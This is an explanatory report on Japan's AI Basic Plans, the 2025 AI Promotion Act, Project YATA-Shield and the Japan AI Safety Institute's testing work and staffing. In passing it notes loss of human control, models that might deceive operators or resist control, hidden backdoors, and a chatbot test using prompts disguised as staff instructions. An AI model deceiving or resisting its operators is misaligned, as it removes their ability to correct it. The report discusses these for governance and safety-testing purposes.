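# Japan's AI Basic Plan under the 2025 AI Promotion Act

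## What is the AI Basic Plan, and how was it adopted?

The AI Basic Plan is Japan's national strategy for artificial intelligence. It covers how the government intends to spread the use of AI, build up a domestic AI industry, manage the risks, and prepare workers and schools. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires the government to have such a plan. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with a second on 14 July 2026. Both plans give instructions to ministries but create no legal duties for companies.

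### The Act behind the plan

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on promulgation on 4 June, and the chapters on the plan and the body that drafts it took effect on 1 September. The government's English translations call it the "AI Act", which could be confused with the European Union's law. *AI関連制度整備の世界的潮流* (Tsuda and Fujii, 2026), a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, describes the Act, the plan and a set of national guidelines as the three pillars of Japan's AI strategy.

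The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles, most of which concern what the state itself should do. Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan is to keep the ability to research and develop AI at home, make its AI industry more competitive, and take a leading role in international cooperation. One paragraph of the article lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of improper use, and prescribes transparency and "other necessary measures" in response. Article 13 requires the state to write guidelines on the proper conduct of AI research and use, in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the state collects information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies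 and research institutes guidance and advice based on its findings.

Article 7 comes closest to imposing a duty on business, saying that any company that develops, provides or uses AI commercially "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. But the Act sets no penalty for breaching this duty or any other. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a lawyers' guide, the government can issue guidance under Article 16 to a company that breaches its obligations and publish the company's name if it thinks this necessary. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, so the power presumably rests on its closing words about providing information and taking other measures.

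Supplementary Article 2 requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends, and to act on the results if it sees a need, but sets no deadline. The amendments now under discussion would go well beyond the Act's current reliance on cooperation.

Under Article 18, the AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan, and the Prime Minister submits it to the Cabinet for decision and then publishes it. Changes to the plan follow the same procedure, and the article gives the Diet no vote. The Prime Minister chairs the Headquarters, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. So the people who approve the draft at the Headquarters are, apart from a few stand-ins, the same people who adopt it in Cabinet some days later.

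A Cabinet decision commits the ministers collectively, and through them their ministries, but it cannot impose obligations on private companies. To make an item in the plan binding on companies, a ministry has to get a law through the Diet or use powers it already has under another statute. One item has already led to a law. In the first plan, the Cabinet told the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, to work towards an early bill on when AI developers need people's consent to use their data. By July 2026 the bill had become Act No. 56 of 2026. The Act waives consent for passing personal data to third parties where the only use is AI development that counts as compiling statistics, and it penalises those who break the conditions.

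### From outline to Cabinet decision

Drafting the plan took less than four months. At its first meeting, in September 2025, the Headquarters considered an eleven-page outline from the Cabinet Office, *人工知能基本計画骨子（たたき台）*. The outline already contained much of the final plan, including its principles, its four policies and a commitment to yearly revision. On 12 September the Headquarters also created the Expert Panel on AI Strategy, its standing group of outside advisers.

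A revised outline, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画骨子*, followed in the autumn. It named a responsible ministry for each measure and added "excessive dependence" on AI to the list of risks. Both outlines listed anxiety about jobs and the economy among the social risks. The English text of the final plan omits this anxiety from its risk list but discusses employment in a later chapter.

Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chairs the Expert Panel. Other attendees at its 4 November meeting included law professors and practising lawyers; executives from Sony, NEC and the start-up Sakana AI; and the director of the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government-affiliated body that evaluates AI safety (Cabinet Office, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要*, 2025). The panel met again on 5 December, and the government took public comments on the draft before finalising the text.

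The Headquarters approved the plan on 19 December in a meeting that ran from 10:20 to 10:30. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第３回）議事概要* (2025), record that it adopted the draft without changes and approved the Article 13 guidelines. They also record statements from thirteen ministers and deputies, followed by seven instructions from the Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi. That can't have left much time for debate. What argument there was over the text had taken place earlier, among officials and in the Expert Panel.

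The Cabinet adopted the plan four days later, on 23 December 2025, and Jiji Press reported the decision the same day in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*. Some web pages wrongly give the adoption date as February or April 2026.

### What the first plan contains

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the English version of the first plan, begins by stating that people in Japan do not yet actively use AI in daily life or at work. It adds that Japan's AI investment trails that of the major economies and even some smaller ones, and that the gap grows each year. It places these problems alongside three older ones: a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. According to the Cabinet Office's lecture slides from July 2026, *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), the working-age population outside Tokyo fell by about a fifth, or some 15 million people, over thirty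 years. Over the same period, annual business investment stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen, and real wages per person rose by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States.

Generative AI use is lowest in some of the industries with the worst labour shortages, which by the plan's reasoning have the most to gain from it. According to *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese online news report, officials later gave the Expert Panel figures from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers. The survey asked whether their workplace had adopted generative AI in any form, including trials. In information and communications, 46.8% said yes, compared with 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in logistics and transport, and 8.9% in health and social care.

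The plan is for Japan to use AI first and build it second. Workplaces apply AI to their own problems, record the experience as data and share that data across organisations. Japanese developers then use it to make "Trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is safe, transparent and fair. The drafters admit that Japan fell behind on the scale of its investment. They are betting that money is moving from large general-purpose models towards applications for particular industries, where good industrial and medical data should count for more. The stated aim is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", which the Japanese text puts more concretely as the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI.

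The plan's three principles are to promote innovation while mitigating risks, to respond to change in an "agile" way through repeated cycles of planning and checking, and to treat domestic and foreign policy as one. Under these principles, the plan sets out four policies, each with a short slogan and a list of measures. It names the ministries responsible for every measure, and where several share a task, a symbol usually marks the coordinating ministry.

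| Policy | Slogan | One of its measures | Lead ministry or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate AI utilisation | Adopt AI | Put generative AI into government work through a shared platform | Digital Agency |
| Strengthen AI development capabilities | Create AI | Promote data centres and the power and communications networks they need | Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| Lead AI governance | Enhance AI Trustworthiness | Respond to cyberattacks and fraud that use AI | National Police Agency |
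| Transform towards an AI society | Collaborate with AI | Consider who should be liable when AI causes damage | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |

The document's most practical feature is that it names the ministries responsible for each measure. The measures themselves are often vague. Most begin with "promote", "support" or "examine", and few include a date or a budget. Takaichi's instructions of 19 December were more specific. She wanted more than 100,000 officials to have access to GENAI, the government's generative AI platform, from May 2026, and said the state would put over 1 trillion yen into AI measures for the time being.

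### Why a second plan followed within seven months

Takaichi ordered the revision before the Cabinet had adopted the original plan. In the last of her seven instructions, she told Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, to expand the plan by the summer of 2026 with a roadmap for public and private investment, covering investment targets, institutional reform, training and data. Five working groups worked on the revision between 2 February and 30 March, and officials published their interim findings in April in a Cabinet Office discussion paper, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

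The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives a further reason, the rapid spread of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, act, check the result and revise the plan in pursuit of a goal. According to the document, AI was no longer mainly an aid for drafting documents and was starting to run whole operations in industry, government and research. The second plan also reports that Japan's gap with other growing countries, in both AI use and private investment, had widened by 2025. Almost all of the period covered by that finding came before the first plan existed, so the finding does not show the first plan's effects.

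According to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), the Headquarters settled the text of the second plan at its fifth meeting, on 10 July 2026. The Cabinet adopted it on 14 July.

### What changed outside safety

The four policies remained, with lightly edited titles. The Cabinet added a fourth principle, "trial, learning and iteration", under which organisations should try things without insisting on infallibility or precedent. The idea came from the working group on institutions, whose members wanted officials to keep improving rules after they took effect. They also wanted more caution wherever life, health or human rights are at stake.

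The second plan is organised around "AI transformation", or AX, which means rethinking decisions and work on the assumption that AI is available. It applies this idea to every organisation in the country, starting with the government. The first plan used the term under only one measure, to describe a type of corporate reorganisation. The government's main example of AX is GENAI, which had reached 180,000 officials by July, well past Takaichi's target.

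The industrial strategy narrowed to two kinds of AI. "Vertical AI" is built for one field, such as shipbuilding or materials, and combines that field's data, models and applications in a single system. "Physical AI" controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Vertical AI is meant to capture what experienced workers know, including things nobody has written down, so that physical AI can later use that knowledge in machines. According to the April paper, the strategy narrowed because members of the industry working group doubted that Japan could win in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products, against countries that were several years ahead and had far larger budgets.

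The strategy's weak point is that it depends on Japanese workplaces having good data and being willing to share it. The same April paper acknowledges that earlier data strategies had not succeeded. Staff see preparing data as a burden, and companies worry about confidentiality. The second plan calls for using data before it is fully structured, in the hope that visible benefits will persuade people to do the rest. That is plausible because current models handle messy data well, but it doesn't address confidentiality, for which the plan relies on separate measures to protect trade secrets.

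"AI sovereignty" is the other new heading. It means being able to choose and run AI without depending too heavily on any one country or company, while making Japan hard to replace as a supplier of chips, materials and equipment. The first plan had already called for "autonomy and indispensability", so the change is largely in emphasis. The Cabinet describes the goal as "open" sovereignty and wants to share the work with like-minded countries rather than make everything at home.

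The second plan also gives larger figures, citing in a footnote projections of roughly 100 trillion yen in public and private investment by fiscal 2040 across vertical AI, physical AI and semiconductors. The English wording is garbled, but semiconductors appear to account for 68 trillion yen of the total.

### Revision and progress indicators

Both plans commit the government to revise the text "in principle annually", after hearing from the Expert Panel. The Headquarters is supposed to follow up on each measure and monitor progress against benchmarks. The Cabinet Office's English digest, *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), promises "appropriate benchmarks and KPIs" (key performance indicators).

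The government has not yet chosen those indicators. According to papers for the Expert Panel's meeting of 26 October 2026, reported by 日本時事新聞, a working group of six, including Matsuo, was given the task. The group was due to start in November and to choose the indicators, and the method of monitoring them, before the fiscal year ends in March 2027. Its questions include how to measure whether AI has changed the way an organisation works, which an adoption rate cannot show, and whether total public and private investment should be an indicator. Months earlier, a member of the industry working group had complained that nobody had worked out how much investment Japan needed.

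On this timetable, the indicators will arrive about fifteen months after the first plan and only about three months before the next one, "AI Basic Plan 3.0", which the papers tentatively schedule for around June 2027. Ministers are due to produce an interim package by the end of 2026, with a concrete description of AX, principles for regulatory reform and an action plan for using AI.

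## What do the plans say about safety and reliability?

Both plans treat safety largely as a way to get more people using AI. The first plan, in the Cabinet Office's English text, says AI's risks "understandably cause public anxiety". It aims to dispel that anxiety so that people will try AI, the first step in the plan's cycle from use to development. The government's role is to spot risks early and keep AI transparent, fair and safe.

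### Is safety an aim or a means?

Most of the wording presents safety as a means to other goals. The first principle in both plans is to "thoroughly promote innovation while mitigating risks", and the stated purpose of AI governance is to support the cycle of use and innovation. The Act's purpose clause, in the Japanese Law Translation version, ends with the goals of better lives for citizens and sound development of the economy, either of which could include safety.

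Some evidence points the other way. Both plans commit Japan to a human-centred society that respects individual dignity, and the second plan includes measures that would do little to raise AI use, such as advice for people harmed by AI. Its national security material doesn't depend on the adoption argument, since Japan would need to defend its power grid against AI-enabled attacks even if nobody in the country used AI.

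The difference affects priorities, because a government that wants to reassure people has more reason to work on what they already worry about, such as fake videos and leaked data, than on failures that only specialists expect.

The argument also assumes that anxiety keeps people from using AI, and the evidence for that is thin. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* (2026) reports that 55% of people aged ten and over use generative AI, based on a 2026 survey for the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body. Of the 1,442 users who answered the detailed questions, about 60% worried about disinformation, and similar shares worried about privacy and about losing their ability to think. Yet 70% used AI at least once a week, and about 57% said it had improved their lives, while only 1.5% said it had made them worse. Many people therefore use AI despite their worries, but because the detailed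 questions went only to users, the survey can't show how many others stay away out of worry. The first plan also attributes low use to people not understanding AI's effects and risks well enough.

Both plans use "Trustworthy AI" to mean more than safety, transparency and fairness, which they group under "appropriateness", the Act's umbrella word for proper conduct, but neither defines the term in one sentence. They also give it a national meaning. The plans call for AI that reproduces the trustworthiness they say Japanese society has long cultivated, and for developers to build and evaluate models around Japanese culture and customs. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the December 2025 meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, the communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, called for trustworthy AI strong in knowledge specific to Japan, so that the country would not depend too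 heavily on foreign systems. However, a model that knows Japanese customs well may still be easy to misuse, and a foreign model may be safe.

### Which risks do the plans name?

The first plan sorts risks into three groups. The technical risks are misjudgements, inappropriate outputs and "hallucinations", which are false statements that sound plausible. The social risks are bias and discrimination, crime, excessive dependence on AI, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, and disinformation. Cyberattacks are the only example given of a national security risk.

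The second plan keeps the three groups and adds risks from agentic AI, according to the Cabinet Office's English text. These include a chain of malfunctions that ends in a large-scale failure, unclear responsibility when a system has acted on its own, and a cyberattack in which an AI agent finds a weakness, builds the attack, carries it out and revises it as it goes. The plan also puts the effect on jobs back among the social risks and mentions recent disputes over the unauthorised use of people's faces and voices.

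CBRNE terrorism, which uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, is also new, but it appears in a measure rather than in the risk list. The measure puts the National Police Agency in charge of responding to cyberattacks, fraud and terrorism that exploit AI. The only method it mentions is a better response to AI-related cyber incidents, which would do little against a biological weapon.

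Neither plan explicitly mentions loss of human control, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot stop or correct. The second plan comes close in several places. It calls for guardrails and for "control functions" in the design of AI models, and a footnote describes three ways of keeping people responsible. People can take part in each task, design and monitor a process that AI carries out, or use AI as a tool while keeping the initiative. These are described as ideas under discussion, and the government does not choose between them. The plan also says that AI can now create AI, but presents this as a technical advance.

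The plans don't name loss of control as a danger. They mostly describe AI that breaks down or that people misuse, whereas loss of control could come from a system that works very well towards the wrong goal. Guardrails and human oversight would help in both cases, so the plans offer some protection, but no ministry has the task of studying loss of control.

### What did the first plan set in motion?

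The first plan's opening governance measure is to study harms such as deepfakes under Article 16 of the Act. The Cabinet Office had already reported on two studies in September 2025, one of sexual deepfakes and one of AI in hiring and staff appraisal. It found that AI had made sexual deepfakes easy to produce and that a non-profit organisation was seeing more victims. It also found that vendors sold AI systems for interviews, pay reviews and staff placement, but few employers used them. In both cases it promised to keep monitoring the issue and consider countermeasures.

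In January 2026 people were using Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, to make fake sexual images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X Corp to make improvements immediately. The company had not replied by 16 January, when the minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider all options, including legal measures, as Reuters reported in *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). According to the news agency Bernama, the next step under the AI law would have been guidance. Guidance would have been a second request, with no penalty for ignoring it.

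Three other measures concern detection, government use and liability:

- **Detecting AI-generated content.** The communications ministry supports technology such as digital watermarks, which mark a file as made by AI. One study in its programme casts doubt on how much labels can do. In *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), a University of Tokyo team showed videos to 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India, and compared strong warning messages with discreet labels. The discreet labels, which are now the usual kind, did little to make viewers more wary. Detection is still necessary, since nobody can label what they cannot identify, but it won't be enough by itself.
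- **Government use of AI.** Officials must be able to account to the public for decisions they make with AI, which means keeping the grounds for each decision clear.
- **Civil liability.** The economy ministry was to lead work on who should pay when AI causes damage. Digital Agency slides from September 2025, *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向*, already list a study group on the subject. In the second plan the Cabinet Office takes over as coordinator, and the question extends to agentic AI.

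The first plan also calls for test platforms that measure AI's performance and trustworthiness objectively. Much of the related work falls to AISI.

### What do the Article 13 guidelines expect?

The AI Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), the national guidelines that Article 13 requires, gives the fullest account of good conduct. It lists ten elements for everyone to consider: human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. The Headquarters declined to set a single definition or standard of appropriateness. Safety here means that AI does not harm life, body or property, and a footnote extends this to the damage deepfakes do to people's freedom and honour. Under human-centricity, a person should make the final decision on the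 scope and conditions of AI use.

Companies that develop or provide AI, including foreign ones, face the longest list of expectations. They should manage risks from design to deployment, with senior management involved, and tell users what a system cannot do and how it must not be used. They should work to prevent crime, errors, bias and unintended behaviour, and add watermarks or similar technology "as necessary". A footnote recommends internal testing and independent outside testing, including "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Providers should also have a plan for keeping services running if a system fails.

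The guidelines are more specific about training data. Developers and providers should show the websites or other information behind an AI system's answers. If asked to disclose training data, they should respond as far as they can, and even when the data is a trade secret, they should consider the request sincerely and discuss it. Companies whose AI has a large social impact should also try to find ways to return some of the benefit to the owners of creative work. The Headquarters sets no threshold for a "large" impact.

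Under the plans, each ministry must appoint an AI governance officer, and local governments must name someone responsible for managing AI risks. Citizens are expected to obey the law, check the source and accuracy of AI output, make their own decisions, and not use AI for slander or disinformation.

Much of this is sensible, but it would be hard to show that a company had fallen short. Many of the expectations come with phrases such as "within reasonable limits" or "it is desirable", and companies are to adjust their response to their size, role and risks. In its more detailed guidelines for business, the communications ministry (MIC) says the government avoided binding rules because lawmaking is slower than AI development and detailed obligations might hold back innovation.

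In *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the law firm One Asia Lawyers argues that the national guidelines and the business guidelines, which the government updated in March 2026, fill the gaps in the Act and set the standard of conduct in practice. It therefore warns clients not to ignore safety and reliability.

### What is responsible agile governance?

The second plan calls its approach "responsible agile governance". It builds on the "agile" principle of the first plan and has three parts.

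The institutional part is the constant review of laws, guidelines and how officials apply them. For this, the AI Strategic Headquarters is to gather information on incidents, technical trends and foreign developments, then encourage ministries to inspect their own rules. In the English text, ministries will do this "voluntarily", so the approach relies on cooperation even inside government.

The technical part is to build controls into AI models and test whether they work. AISI is to develop the ability to evaluate models and their guardrails. The government is to set up a way to pass the results to the ministries that write the rules, since a worrying result might otherwise have no effect.

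The organisational part covers training, clear responsibility and attention from senior managers. For example, executives are to lead efforts to reduce the risk of cyberattacks across the organisation. They are also to use highly capable frontier AI (the plan's term for the most advanced general models) to find and fix weaknesses faster.

The government will need new rules for its own use of AI because it intends to introduce AI agents on GENAI. In the plan, it promises rules for public bodies that adopt agents, along with points for officials to watch to protect citizens' rights and keep decisions transparent and fair. The promise appears twice, with the Digital Agency as coordinator in one place and the Cabinet Office in the other. Neither version has a date, although GENAI is already widely used.

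### Project YATA-Shield

The second plan's most detailed safety measure is on cybersecurity. It builds on Project YATA-Shield, a package that ministries and agencies adopted in May 2026 at their first joint meeting on AI and cyberattacks. The meeting was largely a response to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

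Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* links the revision of the whole plan to models like Mythos, which can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. That link explains the emphasis on cyber defence better than the timing of the revision, which the Prime Minister had ordered before Mythos came out.

YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred Japanese mirror. The health ministry's slides, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, set out nine measures. Five cover finding and fixing flaws, and include work with foreign governments and large technology companies. The other four cover infrastructure operators and government bodies, and include training and early action in finance that other sectors can then copy.

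Under the package, infrastructure operators should treat security as a necessary investment, get the basics right and install patches quickly. Software vendors should use advanced AI to find flaws before releasing a product, and supply fixes early for products already in use. Government bodies face audits. The measures for operators are requests, but according to the alert that MHLW circulated, ministries will check on their progress. The alert also refers to forthcoming common security standards for critical infrastructure. The government's cybersecurity headquarters adopted these standards on 31 July, as the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa report in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (2026).

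The weak point is that American companies decide who may use the most capable models, which Japan wants to use to inspect its critical systems. According to the MHLW slides, Anthropic had limited Mythos to large technology companies, infrastructure operators and similar organisations, and OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5-Cyber model only to some verified users. In November 2026, the iTnews article *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data from US AI firms* reported that the government would ask for advance information about software flaws.

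By then a wave of data breaches had hit dozens of Japanese companies and government agencies. On 6 November the government announced an emergency package worth 10 billion yen, about $63 million, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The package includes a team of experts who will use AI to look for weaknesses and a "cyber rescue team" to help companies after an attack. The breaches suggest that advice alone was not protecting enough organisations, but they don't prove that YATA-Shield was bad advice, since some victims may have ignored it or never received it.

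### People harmed by AI, and the review of the Act

The second plan says much less about protecting individuals. The Children and Families Agency is to coordinate "necessary measures as appropriate" for young people, but the plan doesn't specify them. Elsewhere it recommends offline learning and physical experience, so that children don't lose abilities by depending on AI.

The government plans to improve public advice services for people harmed by AI and to help companies set up their own complaint systems. These measures could help people who don't know where to get help, but they create no right to compensation. The plan is more specific about the use of a person's voice without permission. The government will write guidance on how existing law applies and consider amending the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

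The plan also commits the government to review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously", citing the risks from highly capable frontier AI. Like the Act's own review clause, this commitment has no deadline, but it makes the review part of the government's regular work.

What separates the measures in practice is whether they have a definite product.

| Measure | Lead | Concrete output |
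|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on appropriateness | Cabinet Office | Guidelines of December 2025 |
| Studies of harm under Article 16 | Cabinet Office | Findings on deepfakes and hiring, September 2025 |
| Detection of AI-generated content | Communications ministry | Research and trials, with reports in March 2026 |
| Cyber defence | Cabinet Secretariat | Project YATA-Shield, May 2026 |
| Rules for AI agents in government | Digital Agency and Cabinet Office | Intent only: rules promised, no date |
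| Advice for people harmed by AI | Cabinet Office | Intent only: expansion promised, no target |
| Protection of young people | Children and Families Agency | Intent only: no measure specified |

In all four cases with a concrete output, the work had begun before the Cabinet adopted the plan that lists it. So far, the plans have done more to collect and coordinate existing safety work than to start new work.

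### The Hiroshima AI Process and other international work

Japan's main claim to international leadership is the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched at the G7 summit in May 2023. The process produced guiding principles for everyone involved in AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. Both are voluntary. Countries that support the process can join a Friends Group, which had 60 members by December 2025. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports on how they manage AI risks, but only 24 had done so by December, according to the AI Strategic Headquarters.

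The process also influences domestic policy. The Article 13 guidelines refer companies to the code of conduct and suggest using the reporting system and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to manage risks. A foreign company that already follows these has less to change in Japan. The drawback is that the international code, like the domestic guidelines, relies on companies to comply voluntarily.

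The first plan promised to promote the process, and the second promises to develop and expand it. The economy ministry takes part in the joint committee where ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, write AI standards. The standards work may prove more practical, because buyers can write a standard into a contract. Both plans also promise an active role in talks on military AI and cooperation with South-East Asia and other developing regions, partly to help Japanese AI companies sell there.

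In the second plan, the government promised to hold an AI summit in Japan. The first plan did not mention one. On 19 December 2025, the day the Headquarters approved that first plan, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for such a summit in an urgent proposal. The Cabinet Office is now in charge of organising the summit "at an early date", with no year given.

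## What role does the Japan AI Safety Institute have?

AISI is the Japanese government's technical adviser on AI safety. It writes guides, publishes testing tools and works with similar institutes abroad, but it cannot inspect a company, demand access to a model or stop a release. Both plans would have it test AI models itself, but in spring 2026 it lacked the staff and equipment to do so.

### A small office with many ministries behind it

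The government founded AISI in February 2024. Britain had set up a similar institute around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister, ordered a Japanese one that December. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public technology and research bodies take part, according to the institute's overview slides (J-AISI, 2026). The secretariat is part of one of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, and a steering committee under AISI's director reviews projects.

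Akiko Murakami, who started her career at IBM Japan's research laboratory, has been AISI's director since 2024. She is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a 7 April paper on strengthening the institute, describes AISI as a neutral public body that checks whether AI is safe and reliable. Yet the paper's draft purpose for AISI is the plans' goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". That purpose could conflict with AISI's neutrality if an honest test result put people off a product. In comments included in the Cabinet Office's other April paper, a member of the working group on AISI warned against treating the task as dispelling worries, and said the state should tell people accurately where the risks are and let them decide.

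### Guides, tools and standards

AISI mostly publishes advice for companies. One of its two main guides covers what to check in an AI system, and the other explains how to run a red-teaming exercise. In March 2025, AISI updated the first with checks for systems that handle images and other media, and the second with detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype. It has since published guidebooks on data quality and on the job of a chief AI officer, and it helps the economy ministry keep the AI Guidelines for Business up to date.

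In January 2026, AISI published a framework for handling AI incidents. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) presents it as an extension of the methods cybersecurity teams already use. The framework assumes some failures will happen, so companies should prepare to limit the damage, including damage that starts with a supplier.

AISI's staff also help draft international standards. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

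### How a guide becomes a test

A company that reads the evaluation guide still has to turn its general advice into tests, which takes expertise and a good deal of trial and error. To help, AISI released a free, open-source tool in September 2025, as it explains in J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Suppose a bank wants to check a customer-service chatbot:

1. **Choose a quality to test.** The guide lists ten, including explainability, data quality and robustness. J-AISI (2026) defines robustness as stable output when the system receives unexpected inputs, such as adversarial prompts, garbled data or mistakes.
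2. **Write test items and collect inputs.** One item might be that the chatbot never reveals another customer's balance. The inputs would then include plain requests, misspelt ones and requests disguised as instructions from bank staff.
3. **Run the test.** The bank feeds the inputs to the chatbot and checks its answers against each item.
4. **Adapt and repeat.** The bank adds questions about its own products, changes the tool's code if necessary and tests again after each update.

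The tool comes with a dataset and the software to run it, so the bank does not have to build these from scratch. About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to tell AISI what the tool lacked.

The method is limited because a chatbot can pass every question in the set and still fail on one outside it. Because the dataset is public, a developer could also train a model to do well on it. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), one of AISI's partners, is developing a platform that automatically and continually tests models with borderline questions. In October 2026 it began work with the companies Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet to put the platform into operation in the next fiscal year, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

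Cabinet Office officials wrote in April that AISI lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. AISI's annual report, dated a week earlier (31 March), gives the impression that it builds its own tools. The officials wrote that NEC and other contractors had built a tool that checks for harmful output, apparently the one described above, and that AISI had published it under its own name. The National Institute of Informatics had made a safety dataset that AISI supplied to other countries. According to the officials, AISI also had not looked for hidden backdoors in models or for attempts to steer users' political views. They blamed a shortage of people and money.

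### The promise to double the staff

In the first plan, the Cabinet promised to roughly double AISI's size "immediately". AISI had roughly 30 people when the draft appeared, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The Cabinet's benchmark was the UK AI Security Institute, which by the plan's figures had about 200 people and an initial budget of £100 million (about ¥20 billion) as of September 2025.

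Doubling would therefore close less than a fifth of the gap:

| | Staff | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI before the first plan | about 30 | – |
| After doubling | about 60 | 18% |
| Cabinet Office target for fiscal 2028 | 100 | 41% |
| UK benchmark | about 200 | 100% |

In her instructions of 19 December 2025, Takaichi told two ministers to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026, AISI would get only halfway to that target in three years, and the UK institute is trying to grow to 300. AISI's count of 31 staff in the April paper also makes it look larger than it is, because some of them also hold posts at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. But J-AISI puts both its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office at about 60 people, so doubling its staff would bring it level with them.

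AISI's staff did not double "immediately", as it still had about 30 full-time and part-time staff at the end of March 2026. Its July overview gives no headcount, so it is unclear whether the doubling has happened since.

In February the Cabinet Office began asking ministries to lend AISI 13 people, to arrive between April and July. Of these, five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on security. They would stay for one or two years, long enough to be useful but too short to build lasting expertise. AISI has to compete with private companies for permanent specialists, but civil-service pay limits restrict what it can offer. The Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee's urgent proposal of December 2025 called for AISI to be free to pay more than the civil service does.

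AISI's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, about 2% of the UK institute's initial budget. A year later the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen AISI, about 44% of that UK budget, although supplementary and start-up budgets are not strictly comparable. The new money covers tests of Japanese-language output, tools for checking AI agents, research on robots that work beside people, and preparations for testing frontier models.

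With so few staff, AISI will probably have to outsource much of this work. The robot research already goes to another public institute. In a related project on AI agents and benchmarks, the Cabinet Office sends money through the economy ministry to IPA, which hires private companies. Outsourcing can produce tools quickly, but AISI still needs people who can judge their quality. Supplementary budgets are also a poor way to fund permanent jobs, and the party subcommittee wanted steady annual grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry instead.

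### What the second plan adds

The second plan brings AISI's work closer to that of the UK institute. The government wants AISI to assess how good models are at cyberattack and defence, and to evaluate highly capable frontier AI proactively to deter events that threaten national security. The table compares the main tasks with AISI's position in the Cabinet Office's April paper.

| Task in the second plan | Position in April 2026 |
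|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models, including their cyber capabilities | No evaluations of its own, and a test environment still to build |
| Collect and share reports of vulnerabilities and incidents | Collection under way |
| Write guidelines for agentic AI | General guides published, with agent guidelines planned |
| Share information in a crisis | Joint arrangements with companies under consideration |

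Under the roadmap in the April paper, AISI would build a test environment in fiscal 2026 and then use it to check whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. These tests all concern misuse. Like the plans, the paper does not list a test for whether a model would deceive its operators or resist their control. The roadmap also tentatively places the arrival of artificial general intelligence within its three-year span, which would leave AISI little time to practise testing.

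AISI is also meant to give technical support to the government's studies under Article 16. In April, the Cabinet Office outlined a scheme for using evaluation results to inform ministries' rules. AISI would provide technical information and advice under this scheme, but it could not require a ministry to act on a bad result.

To do all this, the plan calls for hiring more people with technical expertise. Unlike the first plan, it gives no number or foreign benchmark.

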